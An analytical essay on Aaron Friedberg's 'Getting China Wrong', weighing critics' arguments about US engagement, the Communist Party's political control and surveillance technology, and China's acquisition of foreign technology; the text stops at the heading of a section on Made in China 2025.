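# Aaron Friedberg's "Getting China Wrong" (2022) and the failure of engagement

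## What engagement was meant to achieve and why Friedberg says it failed

*Getting China Wrong* (2022), by the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg, is about engagement, the policy that the United States and its allies followed towards China after the Cold War. Western governments pursued broad economic, diplomatic, scientific and educational ties with China, partly in the hope of changing it. Friedberg argues that they failed to change it as they had hoped. Three decades of trade and investment made China far richer and stronger, but the Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or the Party), which has ruled since 1949, kept its monopoly of political power and its grip on the economy.

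Friedberg had long doubted the policy. In a 2000 article in *Commentary*, he forecast a growing rivalry between the United States and China over the next twenty years, as he recalled in an interview with Barboza (2022), *Aaron Friedberg on What the U.S. Got Wrong About China*. He worked on national security in Vice President Dick Cheney's office from 2003 to 2005, and in 2011 he published *A Contest for Supremacy*, on the two countries' struggle for mastery in Asia. Of the 2022 book's six chapters, two cover the origins of engagement and the reasoning behind it, three cover the Party's response in politics, economics and strategy, and the last covers what the democracies should do now.

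### Two policies under one name

People disagree about whether engagement failed partly because they are talking about different policies. The Cold War version began in earnest with Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971 and aimed to build China up as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. As Friedberg recounts in *Getting China Wrong*, American officials gave Chinese officials satellite photographs of Soviet forces. Jimmy Carter allowed the sale of transport aircraft and radar after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan approved torpedoes and anti-tank missiles. American high-tech exports to China grew thirtyfold by the end of the 1980s. Washington also lifted its trade embargo, lowered tariffs on Chinese goods to the ordinary rate and backed China's entry into the World Bank.

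None of this depended on China becoming freer. Richard Nixon had written in 1967 that the world could not be safe "until China changes", but once in office he told Mao that a nation's policy towards the rest of the world mattered, not its internal philosophy.

The Tiananmen crackdown turned much American opinion against Beijing in 1989, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the reason for this arrangement. Successive presidents kept the ties and gave a new justification for them. Friedberg told Barboza that veterans of the 1970s are telling the truth about their own time when they say they never meant to transform China, and his criticism is of what came later.

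In *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Friedberg told Lindsay that he saw three expectations in the later policy. One, about China's conduct abroad, was that its leaders would benefit from joining the institutions that governed trade, arms control and diplomacy, and would come to see an interest in preserving them. According to USINFO (2000), Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, described the strategy similarly in May 2000, as bringing China into regional and global institutions and helping it become a country that plays by accepted rules. Five years later, Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder".

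Officials and economists also expected China to move towards a Western-style market economy. They thought it would have to shed its state-owned companies to compete abroad, and would need a freer flow of information to innovate. Once China had begun these changes, they believed, it could not easily reverse them.

The boldest expectation was that China would liberalize politically. Economic growth would create a middle class, and middle classes had pressed for political rights in nineteenth-century Europe and, more recently, in South Korea and Taiwan. Samuel Huntington's book *The Third Wave* described democracy as spreading in waves, with one still under way. Supporters of engagement also expected the internet to carry liberal ideas past the censors. These predictions mattered a great deal because policymakers knew that engagement was making China stronger, and Americans could be relaxed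 about that only if a strong China would want roughly what they wanted.

The decision to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces the rules of international trade, brought all of this together. In March 2000 Bill Clinton asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trade status so that American firms could share in the benefits of its membership. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) called the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street" because China would cut many of its tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States would only keep its market as open as it already was. By his figures, private enterprise then made up about a third of China's economy, and 80 percent of business lending went to state firms. He argued that as those firms shrank, the government would no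 longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny" and would have fewer ways to control people's lives. China joined in 2001. In the interview with Barboza, Friedberg argues that Chinese policy began to move away from openness and reliance on the market almost at once.

The same speech contains the best-known line of the period, Clinton's joke that controlling the internet was like trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". Friedberg likes to answer that you can do it if you spend enough money. He told Lindsay that the remark dated from 1997, but the official text puts it on 8 March 2000. Clinton's major China speech of 1997, *Remarks to the Asia Society and the United States-China Education Foundation Board* (Clinton, 1997), discusses modems, fax machines and satellite dishes but doesn't contain the joke. The date matters a little because in March 2000 Clinton was trying to win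 a vote in Congress and had good reason to sound sure of himself.

Alongside engagement, the United States pursued what Friedberg calls balancing, an effort, serious from the mid-1990s, to keep a favourable balance of military power in Asia as a kind of insurance. In his account, balancing was meant to buy time, or "hold the ring", while engagement changed China. In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* debate, *Did America Get China Wrong?* by Wang, Roy and colleagues, he complained that American governments kept engaging while neglecting the military and diplomatic investment that China's growing strength required.

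### A gamble that nobody checked

Friedberg calls engagement "a gamble rather than a blunder" in a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Fooling Ourselves in the Far East*, though he adds that the odds were "always extremely long". In the early 1990s the Soviet empire had just collapsed, mostly peacefully, and optimism about China was reasonable. He faults governments for not continuing to ask whether the gamble was working and for letting the policy run on what he calls autopilot.

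This argument is somewhat in tension with Friedberg's view that the chance of gradual democratization died at Tiananmen in 1989, before the post-Cold War policy had properly begun. On that view, presidents were counting on political change after the chance for it had passed. His answer, more or less, is that this is clearer in retrospect than it was at the time. Democracy was also only one of the hoped-for results, which helps his case.

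Friedberg says money is a large part of why the correction took until the mid-2010s. The China Project's *What ‘Getting China Wrong’ gets wrong about China* notes that the book lists Boeing, Ford, General Motors, Exxon, Motorola, Intel and Coca-Cola among the companies that lobbied to preserve China's trade status. When Washington did try to apply pressure, Friedberg says, the Party could encourage American business interests to lobby against it.

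Friedberg told Kristol (2021), in *Aaron Friedberg III*, that when he worked in Cheney's office after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he sorted each day's papers by topic to see what the government was thinking about. The Iraq pile was giant, the Afghanistan pile was almost as big, and China was "way down at the bottom". In 2002, Party leaders announced a two-decade period of strategic opportunity. Friedberg reads this partly as a bet that the Americans would stay busy elsewhere.

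He also blames Chinese diplomacy, which offered the prospect of help with weapons proliferation, terrorism and climate change, and drew American officials into long high-level dialogues that produced little. Two other causes were the Party's cultivation of sympathetic people in the democracies and wishful thinking among those who supported engagement, while officials who said the policy was not working did some damage to their careers. It is hard to know how much weight each cause deserves. Historians can examine the record of the lobbying and the wars, but the effect of the Party's influence operations is much harder to isolate, since Friedberg told Lindsay that they gave people added incentives to say things they would have thought anyway.

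Friedberg objects to the usual framing of US policy as a choice between engagement as it happened and containment, meaning a policy of blocking a rival's expansion and limiting its power. He says that isolating China in the early 1990s was "not in the cards" and that there was no reason to do it, but that governments could have kept trading while they assessed the results and adjusted their terms to China's behaviour. He has a point about how presidents framed the choice. In 1997 Clinton contrasted engagement with the position of people who wanted to contain or confront China, and in 2000 he told Congress that it could either support China's choice of reform or turn its back.

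Friedberg's middle course lacks detail, however. In the interviews, he describes it more as a habit of reassessment than as a set of measures. The book goes further, suggesting that the democracies could have used their leverage to press for changes in China's domestic politics, slowed the growth of its power and constrained its conduct abroad. Paul Heer, the US National Intelligence Officer for East Asia from 2007 to 2015, reviewed the book in *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, published in The National Interest. He could not see how this approach differed in substance from containment, which Friedberg says he is not advocating. The difference is presumably one of degree and timing, but Friedberg would need to specify which restrictions he means and when they should have been imposed.

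### Did presidents expect a democratic China?

Others had declared engagement a failure before Friedberg's book appeared. The journalist James Mann attacked its "Soothing Scenario" in *The China Fantasy* in 2007. *The China Reckoning* (2018), by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, was the essay that moved opinion in Washington. Campbell had run East Asia policy at the State Department under Barack Obama, and Ratner had advised Joe Biden. They concluded that the United States had badly overrated its ability to shape China. Friedberg welcomed the essay but objected to its claim that all sides had erred. Mann, the scholars Andrew Nathan and Minxin Pei, and a group of Pentagon analysts around Andrew Marshall had been warning of problems for years.

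Several reviewers found the book-length version of Friedberg's argument convincing. The Washington Free Beacon called it "grim but essential reading", and Law & Liberty's *China's Commercial Cunning* recommended it as the "go-to explainer" of the Chinese government and its challenge to the democracies.

The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made the most careful case against the claim that engagement failed. In *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, Johnston (2019) distinguishes Chinese society from the Chinese state. He argues that American officials did expect society to grow more liberal, and that they were fairly accurate. Surveys find that young, urban and internationally connected Chinese are on average less nationalistic than their compatriots. According to Johnston, officials thought political reform of the state was much less certain and would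 need outside pressure and a change of heart in the Party, and it was never their main goal. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that progress on human rights was "by no means inevitable". George W. Bush said in 1999 that trade would nourish habits of liberty, but added that there were "no guarantees".

The speeches partly support him. In 1997 Clinton named six "profound" American interests in China: a stable world, peace in Asia, stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, fighting drugs and organized crime, open trade, and the environment. Democracy was not on the list, but he opened by saying that a China that embraced "free markets, political pluralism, and the rule of law" was deeply in America's interest, and he predicted that a closed political system would become harder and harder to maintain in an open economy.

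Some of Clinton's other statements fit Johnston's argument less well. Early in 1997 he compared the coming growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston quotes this and, generously, takes it to be about pressure on the regime rather than the outcome. In his March 2000 speech, which Johnston cites in a footnote, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", but a moment later he said that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform. He seems to have believed both, or at least to have wanted his audience to hear both.

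Friedberg accuses people who now say that democracy was never the aim of a "retrospective cleaning up of the historical record". Presidents, he told Kristol, "said it and they meant it." J. Stapleton Roy, the American ambassador in Beijing from 1991 to 1995, replies in the *Foreign Affairs* debate that Washington justifies its policies by talking about values but makes them according to its interests, and that critics confuse the two. Speeches cannot settle this dispute, but the governments' conduct might. Johnston points out that American governments put little pressure on China over human rights, but this is consistent with both accounts. They may not have cared very much, or they may have trusted trade to bring about change, which is the error Friedberg describes.

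Leaving democracy aside, the record on Friedberg's other two expectations is more mixed than his verdict of failure on every count. Johnston denies that there is a single liberal order for China to accept or reject. In his view, China strongly supports the United Nations and the norm of sovereignty, moderately supports trade rules, and opposes rules on political rights. He argues that engagement coincided with greater Chinese support for international rules in five of the six areas Clinton listed in 1997, with human rights the exception.

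On trade, he notes that Chinese tariffs were far lower in 2019 than in the 1990s. The OECD's overall index of China's barriers to trade in services fell somewhat between 2014 and 2018. Barriers fell in eight of 22 sectors and rose in ten, but most of the increases were small. These figures measure how easily foreigners can sell to China. They are of little use for judging how far the Party directs the economy at home, which is the larger part of Friedberg's complaint.

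Heer makes a related objection in The National Interest, arguing that presidents after the Cold War mostly wanted to influence China's behaviour abroad and often did. China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, for example, and Thomas Christensen and Patricia Kim, in the debate with Wang and colleagues, attribute China's help over Sudan and in the Iran nuclear talks to American persuasion. Friedberg grants that China cooperated "on some things some of the time". Not all the successes lasted. In 1997 Clinton thanked China for helping to persuade North Korea to freeze and eventually end its nuclear programme, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

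Heer, who was in a position to know, also says that he cannot recall a time when the American government failed to understand what the Party was. But Friedberg is mainly criticizing the top political leaders, and he allows that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies were paying attention. Heer's conclusion that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet" is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no date by which anyone could call the policy a failure. Friedberg was objecting to exactly this kind of open-ended bet.

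### How much could Washington have changed?

The China Project's reviewer accepts much of Friedberg's portrait of American euphoria but thinks he shares the vanity he describes. The reviewer calls the idea that a bolder or wiser American policy might have fundamentally altered China's path "really quite fanciful", given how thoroughly China's leaders have sealed their system against outside influence.

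Friedberg is closer to this view than the review suggests. When Barboza asked him about American leverage, Friedberg said the United States had a great deal and mostly failed to use it, but added, "I'm still skeptical that that would have worked." The one serious attempt supports his doubt but doesn't prove it, because the United States didn't sustain the pressure. In 1993 Clinton tied China's trade status to its human rights record, and he later gave up the link. Johnston says the attempt brought no improvement. Roy, who had to carry out the policy as ambassador, blames infighting in Washington rather than stubbornness in Beijing, because the government had set one American interest against another.

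If pressure would probably not have liberalized China, the harm from continuing engagement without checking its results was to the West's relative power. A government that had checked might have faced an equally authoritarian China, but with a better military balance in the Pacific and less reliance on Chinese rare earths and electronic components, both of which Friedberg raised with Lindsay. This criticism is narrower than the claim that the West could have changed China, and it has better evidence.

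It still requires a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. Johnston imagines that a China the United States had never engaged would still be ruled by a ruthless party, armed, shut out of world markets, and more willing to help Iran and North Korea get nuclear weapons. This is an argument against isolating China in the 1990s, which Friedberg does not defend either. In *Getting China Right*, an adaptation of the book's last chapter, Friedberg considers disputes about such alternative histories impossible to resolve. Heer's concern is a bigger problem for Friedberg because it also applies to the middle course. Heer sees a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and provoke a response. He thinks China's aims may have hardened partly in reaction to American attempts to constrain it. If so, earlier firmness might have given the United States a stronger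 position and also started the rivalry sooner.

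## How the Communist Party kept political control, and what technology added

The Party's leaders shared the American belief that trade and contact could change China's political system, and they set out to prevent that change. They called the danger peaceful evolution, a suspected Western plan to end the Party's rule through ideas and contact rather than war. Friedberg told Lindsay that the phrase came from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who used it in the 1950s about Eastern Europe. The Eisenhower administration would not fight for the Hungarian revolution, but it hoped American ideas would weaken the Soviet bloc from within. Mao and his successors assumed the Americans had the same plan for China, and Friedberg concedes that they "weren't entirely wrong".

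Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy after Mao's death, thought he had no choice, because the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution had left the country in terrible shape. He compared the policy to opening a window, which lets in flies as well as fresh air.

Friedberg begins his explanation of how the Party kept political control with its Leninist structure. A Leninist ruling party is disciplined and insists on a monopoly of political power. He told Barboza that he knew of only one that had willingly given up that monopoly, the Kuomintang in Taiwan. The reviewer for Law & Liberty thinks he blames this structure more than communist doctrine, while the reviewer for Bookish Asia insists that China's leaders are simply communists. The Leninist explanation fits the record better, because a party that cares most about its monopoly can accept private companies and billionaires, as this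 one has, without becoming more willing to share power.

### Tiananmen and the Soviet lesson

In the 1980s some intellectuals in and around the Party discussed political reform, by which a few meant something like democracy. Friedberg says they had sympathizers near the top, though no leader endorsed real liberalization. The crackdown of June 1989 ended the discussion. The Party imprisoned some of these intellectuals, put others under house arrest and drove others into exile, so it lost the insiders that any gradual change would have depended on.

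The fall of communism in Europe frightened the leadership further. According to *The Mandarin in the Machine* (Dobson, 2022), the authorities tightened security around the leaders' compound in Beijing when the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Party sent teams of experts to Russia, Eastern Europe and Central Asia to study why it had collapsed. *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, describes one lesson of these years as the Party's need to detect social grievances early. That is difficult for a government that punishes complaints, because people keep quiet and local officials hide bad news.

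### Why the Party loosened its grip and then tightened it

Around 2000 the Party let people criticize it online within limits and gave lawyers and civic groups more room. Friedberg told Barboza that the Party was trying to strengthen itself, though many Western observers took these changes for the start of liberalization. The Party knew that rising incomes alone would not keep people loyal, and it did not want to go back to pure repression, so it experimented with ways of "letting off steam" that also helped it learn what people were unhappy about.

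This reading is plausible but very hard to refute, since Friedberg can count both the loosening and the later tightening as evidence of the same aim. Research on other dictatorships gives it some independent support. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, summarized that research in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*. Authoritarian governments that allow parliaments, courts and civic groups, but control them, tend to last longer than those that rely on heavy repression. So tolerance can serve a ruling party, but not every Chinese official who favoured it necessarily had that aim.

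Friedberg says the experiments ended because the leaders decided that they had "unleashed dangerous forces". According to the Washington Free Beacon review, the government of Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, was alarmed by riots and demonstrations across the country and by Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto, among other things. Domestic security budgets rose, and Friedberg says the authorities were censoring the internet more heavily, jailing lawyers and closing civic groups "even before Xi Jinping". In February 2011, after uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, Dobson watched truckloads of security officers arrive in a Beijing shopping street. The authorities had banned the city's florists from selling jasmine, the symbol of the Tunisian revolution.

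### From the firewall to the police car

The Party still needed to know what people were unhappy about, and surveillance seemed to offer a way to find out without letting them organize. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report on how China uses new technology for repression, Weber cites the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, who found that Chinese officials see data as an alternative to feedback from below. The result is tech-enabled authoritarianism, in which an authoritarian government uses censorship, surveillance and data analysis to stay in power.

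In 1998 the Chinese government launched the Golden Shield, a plan for nationwide digital surveillance that included the censorship system later nicknamed the Great Firewall. Control starts at the gateways where foreign traffic enters the Chinese network. Equipment there compares the traffic with lists of banned sites and keywords and blocks any matches.

The government makes online platforms responsible for removing banned content because a filter at the border can't catch what people inside China write to one another. Since 2012, according to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), the authorities have added jail terms for spreading "rumors" online, a cybersecurity law that gives the state easier access to data, and a crackdown on unauthorized VPNs, which people use to get around the firewall. A 2017 law also requires companies and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services.

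*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) counts 700 million cameras on the streets, one for every two people. Face-recognition software measures features such as the shape of the nose and eyes, then searches other images for the same person. Similar programs recognize people by their walk or voice. Engagement helped pay for some of this. Commonweal reports that as recently as 2019, American investment funds, retirement systems and universities were investing in SenseTime and Megvii, which supply technology to the police in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghur minority.

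The government has spent the past fifteen years merging the data. Hundreds of cities now have a "city brain", which combines data from traffic cameras, energy meters and city records into a live model that officials watch in a command centre. Two regional systems, around Beijing and Shanghai, together cover about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population.

Police then use the software's results to decide where to send officers, and in Hangzhou the software also clears a path for their cars, which gives a protest less time to form. The authorities have gone much further in Xinjiang. Dobson, drawing on Chin and Lin's book *Surveillance State*, describes officials going house to house to record people's beliefs and the books on their shelves, while checkpoints scanned faces and identity cards. The police bused Uyghurs to "reeducation" camps by the thousand. The journalist Kai Strittmatter,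 whose book is the subject of The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China* (2020), suggests that software alone selected some of the people interned, because officers "don't check each individual case".

Little of this detail comes from *Getting China Wrong*. The book's chapter on politics takes its title from a slogan that Xi borrowed from Mao, "The Party leads everything", and reviewers describe technology in it as one of several means of control. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's review, *Rethinking China's rise*, the book argues that Chinese strategists used engagement to build up their country's technology while "maintaining and even reinforcing the Party's grip on Chinese society". The reviewer, not Friedberg, calls China the largest police state in world history. None of the reviews credits Friedberg with an argument about AI. He spoke most plainly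 about surveillance in the interview with Lindsay, where he said the Party had invested huge resources in gathering information to monitor virtually all its citizens.

### Does China spend more on control than on defence?

Friedberg also told Lindsay that the Party, by its own account, now spends more on domestic control than on its traditional military forces. The Heritage Foundation's *China Copes With Insecurity by Boosting National Security Spending* supports this for 2017, putting spending at about $196 billion for internal security and about $161 billion for the armed forces. Internal security spending also grew faster that year, by 12.4 percent against 7.1 percent for defence.

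More recent figures don't settle whether China spends more on public security than on defence, as Friedberg claims. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reports that the central government spent 1.785 trillion yuan on defence in 2025 and 244 billion on public security. But local governments pay for most policing, and the central figures leave out their budgets, as MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* points out. For Friedberg's claim to hold in 2025, local governments would have had to spend more than 1.54 trillion yuan on public security. The 2025 budget report gave no detailed national breakdown that would show whether they did, according to CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*.

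The official budget categories also complicate the comparison. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* notes that official defence spending excludes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with a central budget of 178.8 billion yuan in 2025, although the military high command controls it. Official security totals exclude the Ministry of State Security. Friedberg's claim was sound for 2017 but may no longer be true, because the defence budget is still growing at about 7 percent a year. It is also weaker evidence that the regime is frightened than he suggests, because the security totals include ordinary policing.

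### What AI adds

Older censorship software looked for banned words, but large language models can detect a mood, such as anger at the political system, even in a post that contains none of them. Weber's 2025 article describes police using models, especially those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks themselves, could act on what surveillance finds. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can execute decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. Weber imagines such a system identifying everyone at a protest, blocking them from public transport and messaging their friends to shun them, though no city has done this. Police in Hangzhou have introduced a humanoid patrol robot. The police maxim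 is "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and for now robots may only identify suspicious behaviour and cannot arrest anyone.

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance technology gets too much credit, and that millions of informers, often unpaid, have done the essential work, "more than cameras or artificial intelligence". Chin and Lin add that the data is spread across thousands of agencies that share it badly, and that local officials have reason to sabotage a system that might expose their failings. Weber answers that merged systems will let Beijing see the streets directly. This could backfire, because the Party has long let people blame local officials for their troubles, and it would lose that excuse if the central government could see everything.

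The system has also failed to anticipate some large gatherings. In November 2022, after a fire in Xinjiang's capital killed ten people, thousands of people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns. These were the largest shows of opposition since 1989. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres to the city of Kaifeng at night. The authorities had watched these rides for weeks, but the crowds still surprised them.

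### Companies, users and the limits of command

Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, who wrote *Governing Digital China*, argue that the state does not give all the orders in China's digital governance. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, they call the system "popular corporatism". The state has become a client of the big technology firms, which have data and skills that it lacks, and this gives the firms some say in how control works. Users also have some influence, because some leave when a platform becomes too restrictive, and companies sometimes loosen their restrictions to keep them. In the scholars' face-to-face national survey, the average user wanted less censorship, and many users took steps to protect their privacy.

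These findings correct Friedberg's picture of a party that simply imposes its will, but they do not refute his main claim. Luo herself compares the government to a driver, and companies and citizens to passengers who give directions. Weber's report shows that their influence does not extend to state surveillance. China passed a law protecting personal information after a successful lawsuit over a zoo's use of face recognition, but no law constrains surveillance by the state. The fieldwork ended with the pandemic, and Stockmann says that researchers could not run such a survey in China today.

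Lind's argument is more of a challenge to Friedberg. Supporters of engagement expected innovation to require freedom, and Samuel Huntington had written in the 1960s that an authoritarian ruler must choose between growth and control. Lind argues that China's leaders studied Singapore and found a balance, which she calls "smart authoritarianism". They gave up some growth to keep control and still made the country a leading innovator. Her account supports Friedberg's view that the Party could modernize without liberalizing. But if a ruling party can tolerate controlled openings for decades, as Singapore's has, China's leaders did not have to close the ones they allowed around 2000, and may have done so out of excessive fear.

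### Do the methods travel?

By Weber's count, Chinese surveillance technology has reached more than 80 countries. Two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, had about a third of the world market for surveillance cameras in 2024. Sceptics have argued that poor governments cannot afford the full system and lack the police and informers to run it. Weber replies that Chinese sellers offer free trials, subsidized prices and state loans, and train the buyers' staff. Ecuador paid for its system in oil. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into the phones of opposition politicians.

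Stockmann told Hendrix that she and Luo had found little evidence of other countries adopting the whole Chinese model. She said a state needs a lot of money to make its technology firms into partners. They had looked only "a little bit" at Vietnam and Singapore. Both accounts can be right, because the equipment sells well and a government can use a camera or a phone-hacking tool against its opponents without copying the Chinese system. Buyers also include democracies such as Britain, so the number of countries buying the equipment is a poor measure of how far repression has spread.

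### How much of this is Xi's doing?

Friedberg calls Xi a "useful fall guy" for people who would rather not admit that engagement was failing before he took power in 2012. He argues that repression, nationalism, assertiveness abroad and high-tech industrial policy were all growing under Hu, and that Xi accelerated these trends without changing their direction. If so, waiting for Xi's successor will not help. Paul Heer, a former intelligence officer, agrees in The National Interest that the Party's aims predate Xi.

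The reviewer for The China Project objects that Friedberg reads current policy back into the past as if it had changed little. The reviewer argues that the colour revolutions, which toppled governments in several former Soviet republics, and then the Arab Spring terrified the Party into a real change of course, with tighter control at home and confrontation abroad. This is a good objection to the claim that policy was continuous, but it doesn't show that Xi caused the change, since both waves of revolt began before he took office.

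David Shambaugh of George Washington University said "Xi Jinping broke the engagement" when discussing his book *Breaking the Engagement* in the Council on Foreign Relations' *C.V. Starr & Co. Annual Lecture on China* (2025). This seems at first to contradict Friedberg, but in the same lecture Shambaugh dated the turning point to 2010, under Hu. He had spent 2009 and 2010 at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *Book Review* (Sergeant, 2025) recounts that when he asked why the academy was obstructing his research, an official told him it no longer felt the need to assist American scholars as it once had.

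Friedberg is right about when the tightening began, but he understates how far it went. Shambaugh calls Xi's government "neo-totalitarian" and says the term did not fit China before Xi. Stockmann says the authorities swung between loosening and tightening under Hu, and that the swings have been smaller under Xi. Friedberg's list of trends also omits the concentration of power in one man. Deng had condemned one-man rule, lifelong tenure and personality cults. *The Broken China Dream*, the Lowy Institute's review of Pei's latest book, lists all three among the features of Mao's rule that Xi has revived. Friedberg attributes Xi's policies to a consensus among the Party's leaders, but outsiders can hardly check whether there was one. Even if that consensus existed in 2012, it need not have included giving Xi so much power.

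## How China acquired foreign technology, and what Made in China 2025 did

The Party treated the economy much as it had treated online critics and lawyers around 2000, allowing it freedom while that was useful and keeping the means to withdraw that freedom. Chen Yun, a colleague of Deng's, compared the market to a bird and the political system to its cage, and Friedberg used the image as the title of his book's chapter on economics. Friedberg told Barboza that the Party thinks about relative gains, meaning China's power compared with that of its rivals. Western economists, by contrast, usually judge a policy by whether it leaves people better off.

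In *The Growing Rivalry Between America and China and the Future of Globalization*, an essay published a few months before the book, Friedberg (2022) calls this outlook "mercantilist-Leninism". He contrasts China with Japan, whose exports alarmed Americans in the 1980s. Japan concentrated on commercial products and relied on the United States for its defence. He argues that China wants to be at or near the frontier in almost every field, especially those with military uses, and depends far more than Japan did on a "massive, systematic, state-supported effort" to steal technology.

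Much of the early technology transfer was American policy. In the book's first chapter, Friedberg describes Chinese planners in the 1980s as less interested in buying weapons than in getting Western technology of all kinds. In 1983 the Reagan administration decided to treat China as a friendly, non-aligned country for export licensing, and allowed the sale of computers, integrated circuits and the machines that make semiconductors. About 80,000 Chinese citizens studied in the United States during the decade, mostly in science and engineering. In 1989 some 43,000 were still enrolled and 11,000 had become permanent residents, so roughly 26,000 had gone home to teach and do research.

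### Trading the market for technology

From the early 1980s, China also asked foreign companies for technology in exchange for access to its market. According to WITA, a trade association in Washington, a foreign company in a strategic sector had to form a joint venture with a state-owned Chinese partner and share its know-how. The Chinese partner learned by making the product with the foreign company's designs, machinery and engineers.

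When China joined the WTO, it promised to stop demanding that foreign firms transfer their technology. Bill Clinton predicted in 2000 that American firms would be able to sell in China without having to "transfer valuable technology". Liza Tobin, who coordinated China policy at the National Security Council under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, quotes this prediction in *China's Brute Force Economics* and says the opposite happened.

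The best evidence on this comes from John Minnich's *Re-Innovation Nation* (2022). Minnich, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went through more than 500 pages of Chinese regulations and counted the central government's formal rules that tied market access to technology. He found 53 in 2002 and 339 in 2012, covering more than 100 industries.

Some of these rules required joint ventures or otherwise limited foreign ownership. Others required a foreign manufacturer to buy a share of its parts in China, so it ended up training Chinese suppliers. The government also favoured products with Chinese intellectual property in its own purchasing, which gave foreign companies a reason to open research centres in the country. China officially encouraged foreign investment in 60 percent of the industries where it required joint ventures, whereas an ordinary trade barrier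 keeps foreigners out. Studies that Minnich cites found that the benefits spread beyond the Chinese partner to its suppliers and other firms in the same industry.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also relied on foreign technology, but they mostly kept foreign firms out and bought licences from American companies, often with Washington's encouragement. Chinese firms buy licences too. The foreign company keeps its patent and collects a royalty, which makes licensing the least controversial channel, though American firms have complained about their treatment afterwards. Menaldo and Wittstock's *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms* lists accusations that Chinese companies and officials pressed local courts to cancel patents and licensing contracts, and that regulatory panels passed trade secrets to Chinese competitors.

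### Purchases, people and theft

A company that buys a foreign firm gets both its patents and its engineers. China had an advantage in such deals because it closed many of its own industries to foreign buyers. In *Partial Disengagement*, Boustany and Friedberg (2019) complained that the United States had stayed comparatively open to Chinese investment while China restricted foreigners in its "strategic sectors".

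China also acquires knowledge through research partnerships and recruitment. The Aspen Institute (2020) lists partnerships with Microsoft in China and with American universities such as Berkeley and MIT, along with efforts to recruit American specialists and bring Chinese students home. Most of this is legal and common among scientists everywhere. In 2008 the Party set up the Thousand Talents Program to encourage Chinese researchers to work in China, and American officials later suspected it was a cover for theft. Menaldo and Wittstock cite research by David Zweig and Siqin Kang that found few cases of theft.

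Supporters of engagement hoped that returning students would also bring back liberal ideas. According to *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, that hope is no closer to coming true than it was in 1872, when China sent its first 120 students to America.

The scale of outright theft is very hard to measure. Tobin cites an independent commission's estimate that Chinese economic espionage and intellectual property theft cost the American economy up to $600 billion a year, and a security firm's claim that one state-backed hacking operation took data worth trillions from about 30 multinational companies. Such figures deserve some suspicion because they value what the owner might lose, which can be very different from what the thief can use. Menaldo and Wittstock point out that a stolen blueprint comes without its designers' practical know-how, and that working out how to use it is expensive.

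Tobin argues more broadly that it makes no sense to assess these practices one at a time. What she calls China's "brute force economics" combines theft and demands for technology with subsidies, closed markets and threats, so a foreign company competes with the Chinese state. She estimates state support for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, at $75 billion. She also concedes that the Chinese government and Chinese companies followed much standard economic advice, such as freeing entrepreneurs, building infrastructure and exploiting a huge home market.

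### How it worked in wind power

According to Minnich, China had effectively no renewable energy technology industry before the government began making these demands. The government used local-content rules to get foreign turbine makers to find and train Chinese suppliers. Between 1995 and 2015 it also introduced 21 ownership restrictions in power generation, a category that includes renewable energy. As a result, foreign manufacturers that wanted a share of the Chinese market had to help Chinese competitors develop.

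One of those competitors was Sinovel, which had agreed on a price for turbine technology from the American firm AMSC but stole it instead of paying. In 2018 a US federal jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy and of trade secret theft that began in 2011. According to court documents that Tobin cites, AMSC lost almost 700 jobs (half its workforce), $1 billion in shareholder equity and $550 million in trade secrets because of the theft. China's wind turbine exports rose from $2.9 billion in 2017 to $7.2 billion in 2021.

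AMSC's losses are well documented, but the export figures cover the whole Chinese industry and start six years after the theft. They don't show how much of the growth came from AMSC's technology, from suppliers that foreign firms had trained, from Chinese engineering, or from a home market that the government partly closed to foreigners.

Solar power followed a similar course on a larger scale. American companies were the first to sell the technology, and in 2006 Chinese planners made it a priority. China made 7 percent of the world's solar cells in 2005 and later more than 80 percent, which was more than twice what it needed at home.

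### Made in China 2025

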